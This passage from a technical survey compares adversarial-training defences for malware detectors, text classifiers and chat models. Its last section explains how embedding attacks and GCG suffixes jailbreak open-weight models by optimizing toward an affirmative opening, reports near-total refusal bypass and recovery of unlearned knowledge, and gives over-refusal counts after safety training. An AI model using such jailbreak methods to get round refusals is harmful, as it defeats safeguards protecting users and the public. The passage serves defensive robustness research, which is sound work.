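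PGD may also have failed because Dyrmishi and colleagues ran it on a neural network trained on the same data as the detector, and vectors that fool the network don't necessarily fool the detector. They couldn't run PGD on the detector itself because it was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, which has no gradient to follow. But MoEvA2 doesn't need gradients, and it failed too.

### Direction and aggressiveness

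Dyrmishi and colleagues explain these differences by comparing the changes that the attacks make. If $\delta_u$ is the change made by an unrealistic attack and $\delta_r$ the change made by a realistic attack on the same input, their *cosine similarity* is

$$\frac{\delta_u\cdot\delta_r}{\lVert\delta_u\rVert\,\lVert\delta_r\rVert},$$

which is 1 if the changes have the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. *Aggressiveness* is the length of a change divided by the distance from the original input to the nearest unaltered example that the model correctly assigns to the target class. For text, the researchers measured both in the model's last hidden layer, and for the other two domains in feature space.

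| Data | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | partial |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | partial |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | full |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | full |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | full |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 42.26 | none |

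They conclude that unrealistic examples help when they are similar to realistic ones in direction and aggressiveness. This criterion separates malware from the other two domains, but it doesn't explain why botnet detectors gained full protection and text classifiers only partial protection. The cosine similarities for Neris and the film reviews are almost equal. Aggressiveness matches much less well for Neris, where the realistic attack moved examples about four times as far as the unrealistic one.

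Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference with an additional factor in each domain. In text, TextFooler's examples were 72% more spread out than the typo examples for positive film reviews, but only 6% more for inoffensive tweets. In botnet traffic, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. This overlap may explain the success on traffic, since a detector that stops relying on the byte count resists both attacks. But with several candidate factors and only three domains, an explanation could easily fit by chance.

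The domains also differed in model type and training procedure. The text classifiers and botnet detectors trained on attacks over several rounds, whereas the malware detector was retrained on a fixed set of examples. A better test would keep the model and training procedure fixed and vary only the direction or size of the training attacks. The large malware figure is also uncertain. The paper reports standard deviations of 629 for MoEvA2 and 0 for AIMED, but the first is impossible for a non-negative quantity with a mean of 0.02 over a few thousand examples. If the two standard deviations are swapped, AIMED's mean of 42 may come from a few extreme files.

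The paper also advises that if unrealistic examples don't help on a small scale, they never will, however much computing power is available. Results from four times as many examples of the same attacks are weak evidence for such a general claim, especially as feature-space training has worked against another kind of malware.

### Conserved features in PDF malware

Tong and colleagues studied detectors of malicious PDF files. SL2013 and Hidost use features of a file's structure, recording which paths exist through its tree of objects. PDFRate uses features of its content, such as the file size and counts of certain keywords. Tong and colleagues used PDFRate with its original numerical features and in a binary version that records only whether each feature is zero.

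The main test attack was EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF. It tries up to 20 generations of 48 variants, and a sandbox checks that they remain malicious. The feature-space attack instead minimized

$$f(x)+\lambda\lVert x-x_M\rVert_2^2,$$

where $f$ is the detector's score for maliciousness and $x_M$ is the feature vector of the original file. A small $\lambda$ allows large changes. The researchers attacked the detector, added the resulting vectors to the training data, retrained, and repeated this until the attack produced nothing new or they reached a fixed number of rounds. The table shows the percentage of 100 malicious files with which EvadeML failed to evade the detector.

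| Detector | Original | Feature-space training | Feature-space training, conserved features fixed | Training on EvadeML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2 | 100 | not applicable | 96 |
| PDFRate, binary | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

Adversarial training in feature space worked better than training on the real attack for the version of PDFRate with numerical features. It gave the two structural detectors substantial but incomplete protection. Making PDFRate's features binary stopped EvadeML completely without any adversarial training, so the choice of features can matter even more than the training.

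A feature is *conserved* if changing it alone would break the malware. Examples are the path to JavaScript that runs when the file opens, and some paths that the script depends on. Tong and colleagues found 8 conserved features among SL2013's 6,087, 7 among Hidost's 961 and 4 among binary PDFRate's 135. They then repeated the feature-space training without letting the attack change these features.

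Unless the conserved features are fixed, the attack can delete the feature that records the malicious script. Training then teaches the detector to flag vectors that may look just like those of harmless documents, which should cause false alarms. The results fit this explanation. Ordinary feature-space training made SL2013 less accurate on unaltered files at low false-alarm rates, and fixing the conserved features recovered most of the lost accuracy. Fixing them removes some spurious attacks from the relaxed set. MoEvA2's constraints did too, but mainly by keeping the features consistent with each other, whereas conserved features connect the vector to what the malware does.

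Standard statistical methods don't find conserved features reliably. A method that selected the eight most useful features for classification picked only three of SL2013's eight conserved ones. Some features help a detector only until attackers change them. For example, malicious files often lack an author's name, but attackers can add one. A detector also can't rely on conserved features alone. One that used only SL2013's eight stopped EvadeML, but it missed 11% of ordinary malicious files at a false-alarm rate of 4%.

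The ranking changed when Tong and colleagues tried held-out attacks. One of these, MalGAN, uses a neural network to choose harmless-looking features to add. Most detectors trained on EvadeML stopped none of its attacks, while those trained in feature space with fixed conserved features stopped all of them. Tong and colleagues count MalGAN as realizable because adding objects to a PDF is easy, although they didn't build the files. In another attack, they rewrote names such as "/JavaScript" in hexadecimal code, which hid them from PDFRate's feature extractor. A version of binary PDFRate that used only conserved features then caught nothing, but the version trained in feature space with those features fixed still caught 98%.

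EvadeML made only real attacks, but they covered a narrow range, and the detectors learned to resist that range. The feature-space attack's examples included impossible files but varied more widely. When the defender doesn't know which attack is coming, training on relaxed examples can therefore give better protection than training on examples of one real attack, provided that the relaxed examples preserve the features the malware needs.

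### Hardening against feasible edits

Training on working malware avoids spurious attacks but takes a lot of computation. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues investigated this kind of training for detectors that read a program's raw bytes. Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* that both the training and the later tests need many adversarial programs.

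Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, reduced the effort with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. They worked on a component of a commercial antivirus product that reads sandbox reports, which list details such as the files a program opened and the commands it ran. The agent earned a reward when the detector accepted an altered report. It could add or replace entries but not remove them, because removal might require rewriting the program. It also couldn't replace calls to system functions, because that might break the program. The researchers retrained the detector on the altered reports after each of 15 rounds of attacks.

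They compared this method, AutoRobust, with gradient-based training in feature space. The table shows the attack success rate (%) of a newly trained agent on held-out reports. The average report has about 1,000 entries.

| Task and maximum number of edits | No hardening | Gradient-based training | AutoRobust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting malware, 1,000 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
| Detecting malware, 2,000 | 80.2 | 71.8 | 1.6 |
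| Identifying the malware family, 1,000 | 100 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Identifying the malware family, 2,000 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 0.5 |

Gradient-based training had almost no effect, as with Windows malware in the experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues. But the comparison favours AutoRobust, because the test agent used the same kinds of edit that AutoRobust trained against. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove that a detector is robust with probability $p$ if the best possible agent succeeds with probability $1-p$. This is close to a definition, and a trained agent is not guaranteed to be the best possible one.

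AutoRobust edits the sandbox reports instead of rebuilding the programs. Running every altered program in the sandbox would have taken about seven years, compared with 45 hours for editing reports. The researchers checked by hand, on a few programs, that such edits are possible without breaking the malware. AutoRobust still searches a relaxed set, but the set is designed to include only reports that working malware could produce.

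*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) found that training Android malware classifiers on realizable examples offers "only conditional robustness benefits", and that the model's architecture and the structure of the feature space are critical. This is consistent with the differences between the PDF detectors.

The choice of realizable attack matters too. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) hardened seven Android detectors with two attacks that transplant code from harmless apps. APG, by Pierazzi and colleagues, always picks the piece of code that lowers the detector's score most. REPLICANT is an agent that uses reinforcement learning to learn which pieces to add. The comparison didn't include feature-space training. In the tests, both attackers had full access to the detector.

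After training on REPLICANT, REPLICANT attacks succeeded 9.9% of the time on average and APG attacks 16.3%. After training on APG, REPLICANT attacks succeeded 62.4% of the time and APG attacks 35.6%. In the clearest case, the random forest, training on APG cut APG's success to 7.8%, but REPLICANT still succeeded 77.4% of the time. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to REPLICANT trying many combinations of code while it learns, whereas APG keeps returning to a few. The PDF detectors trained on EvadeML had the same weakness. Training on REPLICANT did make detectors somewhat less accurate on unaltered apps. In the first month of testing, their average $F_1$ score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, fell from 80.4 to 74.8, compared with 77.3 after training on APG.

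McFadden and colleagues also hardened detectors using only half of the available pieces of code. REPLICANT succeeded against these detectors 8.7% of the time when attackers had the same half, and its success rate rose to 91.3% as they gained access to the other half. Every attack in this test was realizable, so the detectors failed because their training lacked some of the feasible edits. A defender who trains only on feasible edits therefore needs to keep adding new ones as attackers discover them.

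## Text classifiers: embedding perturbations against synonym substitution

An attacker can sometimes change a text classifier's answer by replacing words with synonyms, while keeping the text's meaning. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a film review containing the phrase "I've finally found a movie worse than". A classifier correctly labeled the review negative, but labeled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found". With at most eight candidate synonyms per word, the median review in IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, has $10^{31}$ variants.

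### From words to embeddings

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which a word does not allow. A word enters the network as a *one-hot vector*, a list with a 1 at that word's position in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. A slightly altered list, with 0.99 for "film" and 0.01 for "movie", is not a word. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, therefore perturbed the embeddings. If $s$ is the sequence of embeddings and $y$ the correct label, their perturbation is

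$$r=-\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2},\qquad g=\nabla_s\log p(y\mid s),$$

a single step of length $\varepsilon$ in the direction that makes the correct label less likely fastest. A network could make such steps harmless by learning enormous embeddings, so they normalized the embeddings first.

They also used *virtual adversarial training*, which looks for the perturbation that most changes the model's own prediction and penalizes the change,

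$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid s+r)\big).$$

This needs no labels, so the model could also train on 50,000 unlabelled reviews. Its error rate on unaltered IMDB reviews was 5.91%, compared with 7.39% after ordinary training. Random perturbations helped less, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly at right angles to the gradient.

Miyato and colleagues wanted better accuracy on ordinary text. They said their method was not intended as a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer.

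Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) had the same aim when they developed FreeLB. Ordinary PGD training takes several steps to find a bad perturbation and then trains only on the last one. FreeLB trains on the points along the way too. For texts with embeddings $X$, one update works as follows:

1. Start from a small random perturbation $\delta_0$.
2. Compute the loss at $X+\delta_{t-1}$. One backward pass gives its gradient for both the weights and the perturbation.
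3. Add $1/K$ of the weight gradient to a running total.
4. Move the perturbation uphill, $\delta_t=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta_{t-1}+\alpha\,g_\delta/\lVert g_\delta\rVert\big)$, where $g_\delta$ is its gradient, $\alpha$ is the step length and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ pulls the result back into a ball of radius $\varepsilon$.
5. After $K$ rounds of steps 2 to 4, change the weights once, using the total.

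FreeLB, which trains a model on perturbed word embeddings, raised the score of the pretrained language model BERT from 78.3 to 79.4 on a set of language-understanding tasks. Zhu and colleagues also call their embedding adversary "strictly stronger" than one who edits text, because it can produce embeddings that no text can. That is true only if the perturbations it is allowed include the synonym substitutions. They must stay within a fixed radius, which limits the Euclidean distance between the original and changed embeddings of the whole text. If an attacker replaces 25 words and each replacement moves an embedding by 1 unit, the total distance is √25 = 5 units, so a radius below 5 excludes the attack.

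### Ball, box and hull

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, compared the three shapes of relaxed set from the "film" example. The box and the hull contain every permitted substitution, but a small ball may not. The box is much larger than the hull. A word and eight synonyms are nine points, so their hull has at most eight dimensions, but the box around them can extend in all 300 dimensions of a typical embedding.

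To search the hull, Dong and colleagues wrote each perturbed embedding as a weighted average of the embeddings of the word's synonyms,

$$\hat v=\sum_j w_j v_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}}.$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1 for any $u$, so the attack can follow the gradient in $u$ without leaving the hull. A penalty on the entropy of the weights pushes the average towards a single synonym.

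The table shows percent accuracy on IMDB for an LSTM (a network that reads text word by word) and a convolutional network (CNN). The genetic attack evolves a population of altered reviews, and PWWS replaces words greedily. The "gradient-chosen words" row is for models trained on real substitutions, selected with a linear estimate of how much each would raise the loss.

| Training | LSTM, unaltered | LSTM, genetic | LSTM, PWWS | CNN, unaltered | CNN, genetic | CNN, PWWS |
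| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 87.2 | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| Ball | 84.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 | 84.5 | 36.7 | 46.2 |
| Gradient-chosen words | 83.2 | 72.5 | 66.7 | 80.3 | 51.2 | 74.1 |
| Box | 76.8 | 64.7 | 59.6 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 69.5 |
| Hull | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 | 81.7 | 78.2 | 76.2 |

Hull training even beat training on real words, probably because the linear estimate often picks weak substitutions. Its lead over the box method is harder to interpret because the methods differ in more than shape, with the box method training on interval bounds and the hull method on attacks. The entropy penalty gives a cleaner test because it leaves the hull unchanged. The CNN's accuracy under PWWS was 61.6% without the penalty and 75.7% with a moderate one. Making the proxy attacks more like real words therefore helped the hardening transfer, though the benefit was much smaller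 on a second task.

Part of the protection comes from how hull training changes the word embeddings. Dong and colleagues froze the embeddings from a hull-trained model and trained a new LSTM on them in the ordinary way. It scored 73.4% under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with standard embeddings.

### A certificate for listed synonyms

Hull training searches for attacks and can miss some, so it can't prove that a model is robust. Jia and colleagues used the box because interval bounds, described earlier for images, can be computed for it through the network to prove robustness. They let each word be replaced by up to eight neighbours in a vector space designed to keep antonyms apart, and used a language model to rule out replacements that made the text implausible.

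On 1,000 IMDB reviews, the best network classified 75.0% correctly under the genetic attack, and the bounds certified 74.2%, leaving only eight reviews undecided. A network trained on random substitutions classified 35.2% correctly under attack, but the bounds certified only 0.3%. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took over three hours. The best network's robustness came with a drop in accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

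This also depended on changing the embeddings. With fixed pretrained embeddings, certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2% in development tests. Jia and colleagues added a trainable layer that rearranges the word vectors before the box is drawn, so that synonyms fit into a smaller box. Giving all synonyms the same embedding would be simpler, but it fails because chains of synonyms connect words with different meanings. It would merge 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words into one group, including both "good" and "bad".

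*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied interval bounds to character changes as well as synonyms. But the method hasn't carried over to large language models. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the bounds become too loose to use on a network as deep as BERT.

The certificate covers only sentences made by replacing words, in place, with listed substitutes. It doesn't cover paraphrases, such as "it held my attention" for "I was never bored", or sentences with a word inserted or deleted. Jia and colleagues therefore call this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient for understanding language. *NLP Verification* (2024) calls the mismatch between the region a verifier checks and the sentences that share a meaning the "embedding gap".

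### When the attacker has a different list

Dong and colleagues gave the attacker and the defender the same synonyms. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) removed this advantage for the defender. The attackers could choose from up to 50 replacements per word, and the defenders built their own lists from different word vectors. An attack could change at most 30% of the words in a news item from the AGNews dataset, or 10% in an IMDB review, and had a limited number of queries. All the defences used BERT. The table shows robust accuracy in percent under TextFooler, the synonym attack from the previous section, and BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to propose replacements.

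| Defence | AGNews, unaltered | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB, unaltered | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Training on attacked text | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| Hull, Dong and colleagues | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| Hull, DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| Random synonyms, SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
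| Random masking, RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

DNE, from *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), starts its search at random points in and around the hull. SAFER and RanMASK average predictions over randomly altered copies of the text. FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' variant, removes the ball constraint and takes up to 30 steps. It had the highest robust accuracy in three of the four attack columns and the highest accuracy on unaltered text. The earlier ranking, which put the hull far ahead of the ball, therefore no longer holds.

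Differences between the attacker's and defender's synonym lists explain part of the reversal. When Li and colleagues gave the defender the attacker's synonyms, the accuracy of Dong and colleagues' method under TextFooler on AGNews rose from 28.2% to 39.0%. Without those synonyms, the method had lost about half of its gain over an undefended model. Containment can fail if the attacker uses even one word that is not on the defender's list.

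Enlarging the ball also made FreeLB more robust to TextFooler, but not consistently to BERT-Attack. Under TextFooler, its robust accuracy was 30.5% with a radius of 0.01, 36.1% with a radius of 0.1 and 45.8% with a radius of 1, which was large enough to have the same effect as no limit. Under BERT-Attack, the same three radii gave 43.6%, 40.0% and 42.5%. Li and colleagues think the larger search exposes the model to more of the embedding space. It may also reach more of the real synonyms, which one could test by counting how many lie inside each ball.

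A weak search can make a defence look strong, as happened with SAFER, which combines a model's predictions on randomly reworded copies of the input. Under TextFooler, its accuracy on AGNews was 31.8% when it averaged the scores for the copies and 78.6% when it took a majority vote. TextFooler chooses words by measuring small changes in the model's scores, and a nearly unanimous vote hides those changes, so Li and colleagues recommend averaging scores in such tests.

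### Embedding attacks against word attacks in training

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, reached a less favourable conclusion about embeddings. They trained BERT in several ways and measured how often attacks succeeded, so lower numbers are better. The table gives their IMDB results in percent. A2T and BERT-Attack training use word substitutions, while back-translation adds paraphrases made by translating reviews into another language and back.

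| Training | TextFooler | A2T | BAE | PSO | Average | Training time, minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 80.6 | 59.5 | 68.8 | 46.4 | 63.8 | 79 |
| A2T | 86.5 | 51.1 | 65.0 | 35.3 | 59.5 | 1,601 |
| BERT-Attack | 72.8 | 49.4 | 57.9 | 30.2 | 52.6 | 1,495 |
| Back-translation | 45.9 | 36.4 | 41.4 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 211 |
| PGD on embeddings | 94.7 | 43.0 | 61.0 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 158 |

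Training on embedding perturbations made the model more vulnerable on average, but it protected against A2T better than training on A2T did. This is likely because A2T chooses which word to replace by the size of the loss gradient at the word's embedding, and embedding training reduces that gradient. TextFooler, which deletes each word in turn to see which matters most, succeeded more often after embedding training.

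Altinisik and colleagues conclude that language models need training on real text. But they limited the perturbation to a length of 0.003 and took three steps. Li and colleagues found that PGD training on AGNews raised robust accuracy from 19.1% to only 21.8% at a radius of 0.01, compared with 45.2% at a radius of 1. The negative result therefore applies to very small perturbations. Embedding training again slightly improved accuracy on unaltered reviews, while both kinds of substitution training reduced it.

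### Rankings in 2025 and 2026

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, tested newer defences on more tasks. On short film-review sentences, an undefended BERT classified 6.6% correctly under TextFooler attack, and FreeLB raised this only to 8.6%. Their settings allowed perturbations a radius of 1, but each perturbation started at a size of at most 0.05 and took five steps of 0.03. If the steps have a fixed length, as in FreeLB's formula, no perturbation could exceed 0.2. The comparison did not include FreeLB++ or hull training.

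The best method, at 43.3%, was Wang and Lin's version of temperature scaling, which softens the model's predicted probabilities during training. It takes little extra computing and needs no synonym list. However, Wang and Lin ran the attacks with default settings, and TextFooler relies on those same probabilities to choose words. The method may have removed vulnerabilities or, like SAFER's voting, made them harder to find. An attack that rescales the probabilities before using them would help show which it did.

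Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, returned to small networks and bounded how much the output $F$ can change when the embeddings move by $\delta$:

$$|F(x+\delta)-F(x)|\le\sum_j M_j|\delta_j|+\tfrac12\sum_{j,k}T_{jk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|.$$

$M$ limits the slope and $T$ limits the curvature, and training penalizes both. Since $M$ already limits the slope everywhere, the first sum is a valid bound alone, and adding the second can only loosen it. Any benefit of $T$ must therefore come from its effect on training. The paper describes its results as certified robust accuracy, but the published figures are accuracies under three attacks, which give only upper limits on robust accuracy.

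Those figures also count only reviews that the model classified correctly before the attack. Multiplying them by the accuracy on unaltered reviews gives a rough overall robust accuracy, shown here for PWWS on IMDB. GBM is an earlier method that penalizes only $M$.

| Training | CNN, unaltered | CNN, as published | CNN, overall | LSTM, unaltered | LSTM, as published | LSTM, overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
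| Box | 81.7 | 75.9 | 62.0 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 52.4 |
| Hull | 84.8 | 74.0 | 62.8 | 84.3 | 74.2 | 62.6 |
| GBM | 90.2 | 76.3 | 68.8 | 89.6 | 76.8 | 68.8 |
| S-GBT | 79.4 | 80.3 | 63.8 | 88.4 | 86.1 | 76.1 |

S-GBT is clearly ahead on the LSTM, but it falls behind GBM on the CNN once we count the accuracy lost on unaltered reviews. The hull still beats the box on the LSTM, but the two are nearly equal on the CNN.

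For large language models, *CluCERT* (2025) uses a certificate that doesn't depend on a synonym list. The method keeps $s$ of a text's $n$ words at random, reconstructs a text from them and classifies the result. If an attacker has changed $d$ words, the chance that none of them is among those kept is

$$\binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

If 10 of a text's 100 words are kept at random and an attack changes 5, the chance that no changed word is kept is about 58%, so the attack can shift the probability of any answer by at most 42 percentage points. With two possible labels, an answer that wins more than 92% of the time is safe against any five replacements, synonyms or not. But the theorem compares the texts position by position, so inserting one word at the start can count as changing every position.

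## Chat models: training on perturbed token embeddings

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get the model to comply anyway. A jailbreak can have any length and wording, so an attacker has far more freedom than someone choosing from a list of synonyms. No small relaxed set around a request can include every prompt an attacker might type.

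### How an embedding attack works

The attacker adds some vectors to the embeddings of a harmful request and adjusts them until the model starts to comply. The first few words are usually enough, as Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023), because a model that has begun an affirmative answer tends to continue it. Let $E(x)$ be the embeddings of the request, $e$ the added vectors and $y$ the desired opening, such as "Sure, here is". The attacker minimizes

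$$L(e)=-\log p_\theta(y\mid E(x),e)$$

by repeating the step $e\leftarrow e-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_e L)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The attack's budget consists of the number of vectors, the number of steps and the distance that each vector may move.

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) set no limit on the distance, and their attack needed only nine steps per request on average. The standard search over tokens, *greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG), minimizes the same loss by appending a usually gibberish-looking suffix of real tokens. At each step, it tests many altered suffixes and keeps the best one. Common settings are 512 candidates per step and 500 steps, so a single attack takes 256,000 evaluations of the model. The embedding attack needs less computation because one gradient shows how to improve all the added vectors at once, whereas for tokens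 the gradient only helps choose which replacements to test.

### A threat to open-weight models, a proxy for the rest

Embedding attacks are realizable against *open-weight* models. Anyone can download such a model, run it on their own computer and feed it any vectors they like, so the vectors are real inputs. A company that offers a model only through a text interface doesn't face this threat. Vectors optimized on another model don't help the attacker either, because each model has its own embedding space.

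On four open-weight models, Schwinn and colleagues got past the refusal for at least 99.4% of harmful requests at some point during the optimization. They counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, which can overstate how many answers were useful. A single set of vectors optimized on 130 requests also succeeded on 88.8% of new ones within 30 steps. Fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals took 50 steps to reach the same rate and used four times as much memory. But an attacker who has the weights can do either, so defending only against embedding attacks would not make an open-weight model safe.

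The attack also seemed to recover knowledge that developers had tried to delete, though allowing several attempts per question may explain most of the increase. A Llama2 model trained to forget Harry Potter answered 3.6% of questions about the books correctly without the attack and up to 30.9% with it, close to the original model's 34.5%. For the 30.9% figure, a question counted as correct if any of several attempts gave the right answer. Sampling 100 answers per question without any attack reached 27.8%.

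### Why the attack rarely survives conversion to text

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) optimizes an embedding that makes a reasoning model keep expressing doubt instead of giving an answer. On 50 mathematics problems, the attacked model hit the limit of 4,000 tokens every time, compared with 2% of the time without the attack. An attacker could turn the embedding attack into a prompt by replacing each optimized vector with the nearest token, but this typically returned the attack's loss to its level before optimization.

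Zhang and colleagues found that the nearest token is usually farther away than the attack can tolerate. The example with "film", "movie" and "picture" shows how this can happen. With the score $1-2xy$, the point $(1,1)$ is a successful attack and remains one after any shift shorter than about 0.41. But all three words are 1.41 away and score 1. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, neither adding random noise nor repeatedly projecting onto tokens during the optimization fully solved the problem.

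The nearest text can also be completely unrelated to what a vector does. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, studied *continuous prompts*, which are sequences of vectors optimized to make a language model perform a task. They optimized each prompt $p$ to perform a classification task while staying close to an unrelated text $t$, by minimizing

$$\ell(p)+\gamma\,\frac{\lVert p-E(t)\rVert_2^2}{n},$$

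where $\ell$ is the loss on the task, $n$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ sets the balance. They tried 62 texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. On four of the five datasets, the nearest tokens overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94% on average, while accuracy fell by at most 2% compared with an unconstrained prompt. On the fifth, the overlap was 86% and the loss of accuracy 2.3%.

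A prompt that classifies film reviews can therefore look like an instruction to do something else. The effect was stronger in larger models and with longer prompts. With four tokens, the overlap stayed below 60%. These experiments used GPT-2 models and harmless tasks, but they suggest that even a small region around a text can contain vectors with very different effects. So an embedding attack near a request is poor evidence that a similar wording would work. Training on such attacks may still help, because the model can learn to resist real prompts even if nobody can convert the training attacks into text.

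### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, tested whether it does. Their method, CAT, shifts the embeddings of the request itself instead of adding vectors. For each harmful request $x$ there is a harmful answer $\hat y$ and a safe answer $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The attack searches for

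$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta),$$

where $\delta_i$ is the shift of the $i$-th token's embedding. The limit $\varepsilon$ was between 5% and 30% of the average length of the model's token embeddings, and the attack took ten steps. Training then minimizes a weighted sum of three terms:

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)\;+\;\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u).$$

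The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third uses ordinary requests $x_u$ with good answers $y_u$, so the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The first two terms have cut-offs to stop them dominating.

A second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary requests. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, $p_0$, through the quantity

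$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}$$

and minimizes $(h-\frac{1}{2\beta})^2$. The refusal thus has to gain a fixed amount over the harmful answer, and gaining more increases the loss, which keeps the model from drifting too far. The frozen copy sees the request without the attack.

CAT and CAPO need 20 passes through the model to create one training attack, whereas R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes, needs 2,570 even with shortcuts. Over a whole training run, R2D2 used about 300 times as many passes as CAPO and 700 times as many as CAT.

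The table shows the attack success rates, in percent, that Xhonneux and colleagues reported on 40 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Each request therefore counts for 2.5 percentage points. AutoDAN evolves a population of jailbreak prompts. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, based on the target's answers.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
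| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-Mini | none | 25 | 12.5 | 40 |
| | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2B | none | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 87.5 | 65 | 90 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | none | 75 | 60 | 87.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

These attacks all use real text that lies outside the set of perturbations used for training. GCG adds tokens, and AutoDAN and PAIR rewrite the prompt, while CAT can only shift the embeddings of tokens already there. The improvement therefore carries over to attacks that the training didn't cover. It also depends on the perturbations. Training Gemma-2B with CAPO's loss but no attack reduced GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, compared with 52.5 points with the attack. A single-step attack reduced it by 62.5 points, so even a very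 crude search was enough.

After CAT, PAIR still succeeded as often as before on Phi-3-Mini and almost as often on Mistral-7B. Embedding attacks with no distance limit could still make every trained model give the harmful opening, so the training offers little protection to an open-weight model. Zephyr-7B also became less useful after CAT. It refused 217 of 5,700 ordinary exam questions that the original model had answered, while R2D2 refused 308.

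### Suffixes, paraphrases and mixed training

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, repeated the comparison with more attacks, again on 40 HarmBench requests. They also reported an at-least-one rate, the share of requests for which any of the attacks succeeds. Their own method combines embedding perturbations with PAP, which paraphrases a request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. For a request $x$, let $P(x)$ be the set of paraphrases and $B(x,\varepsilon)$ the ball of allowed shifts around its embeddings. The training methods differ in the set they search:

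- CAT uses $B(x,\varepsilon)$.
- PAP training uses $P(x)$, with no perturbation.
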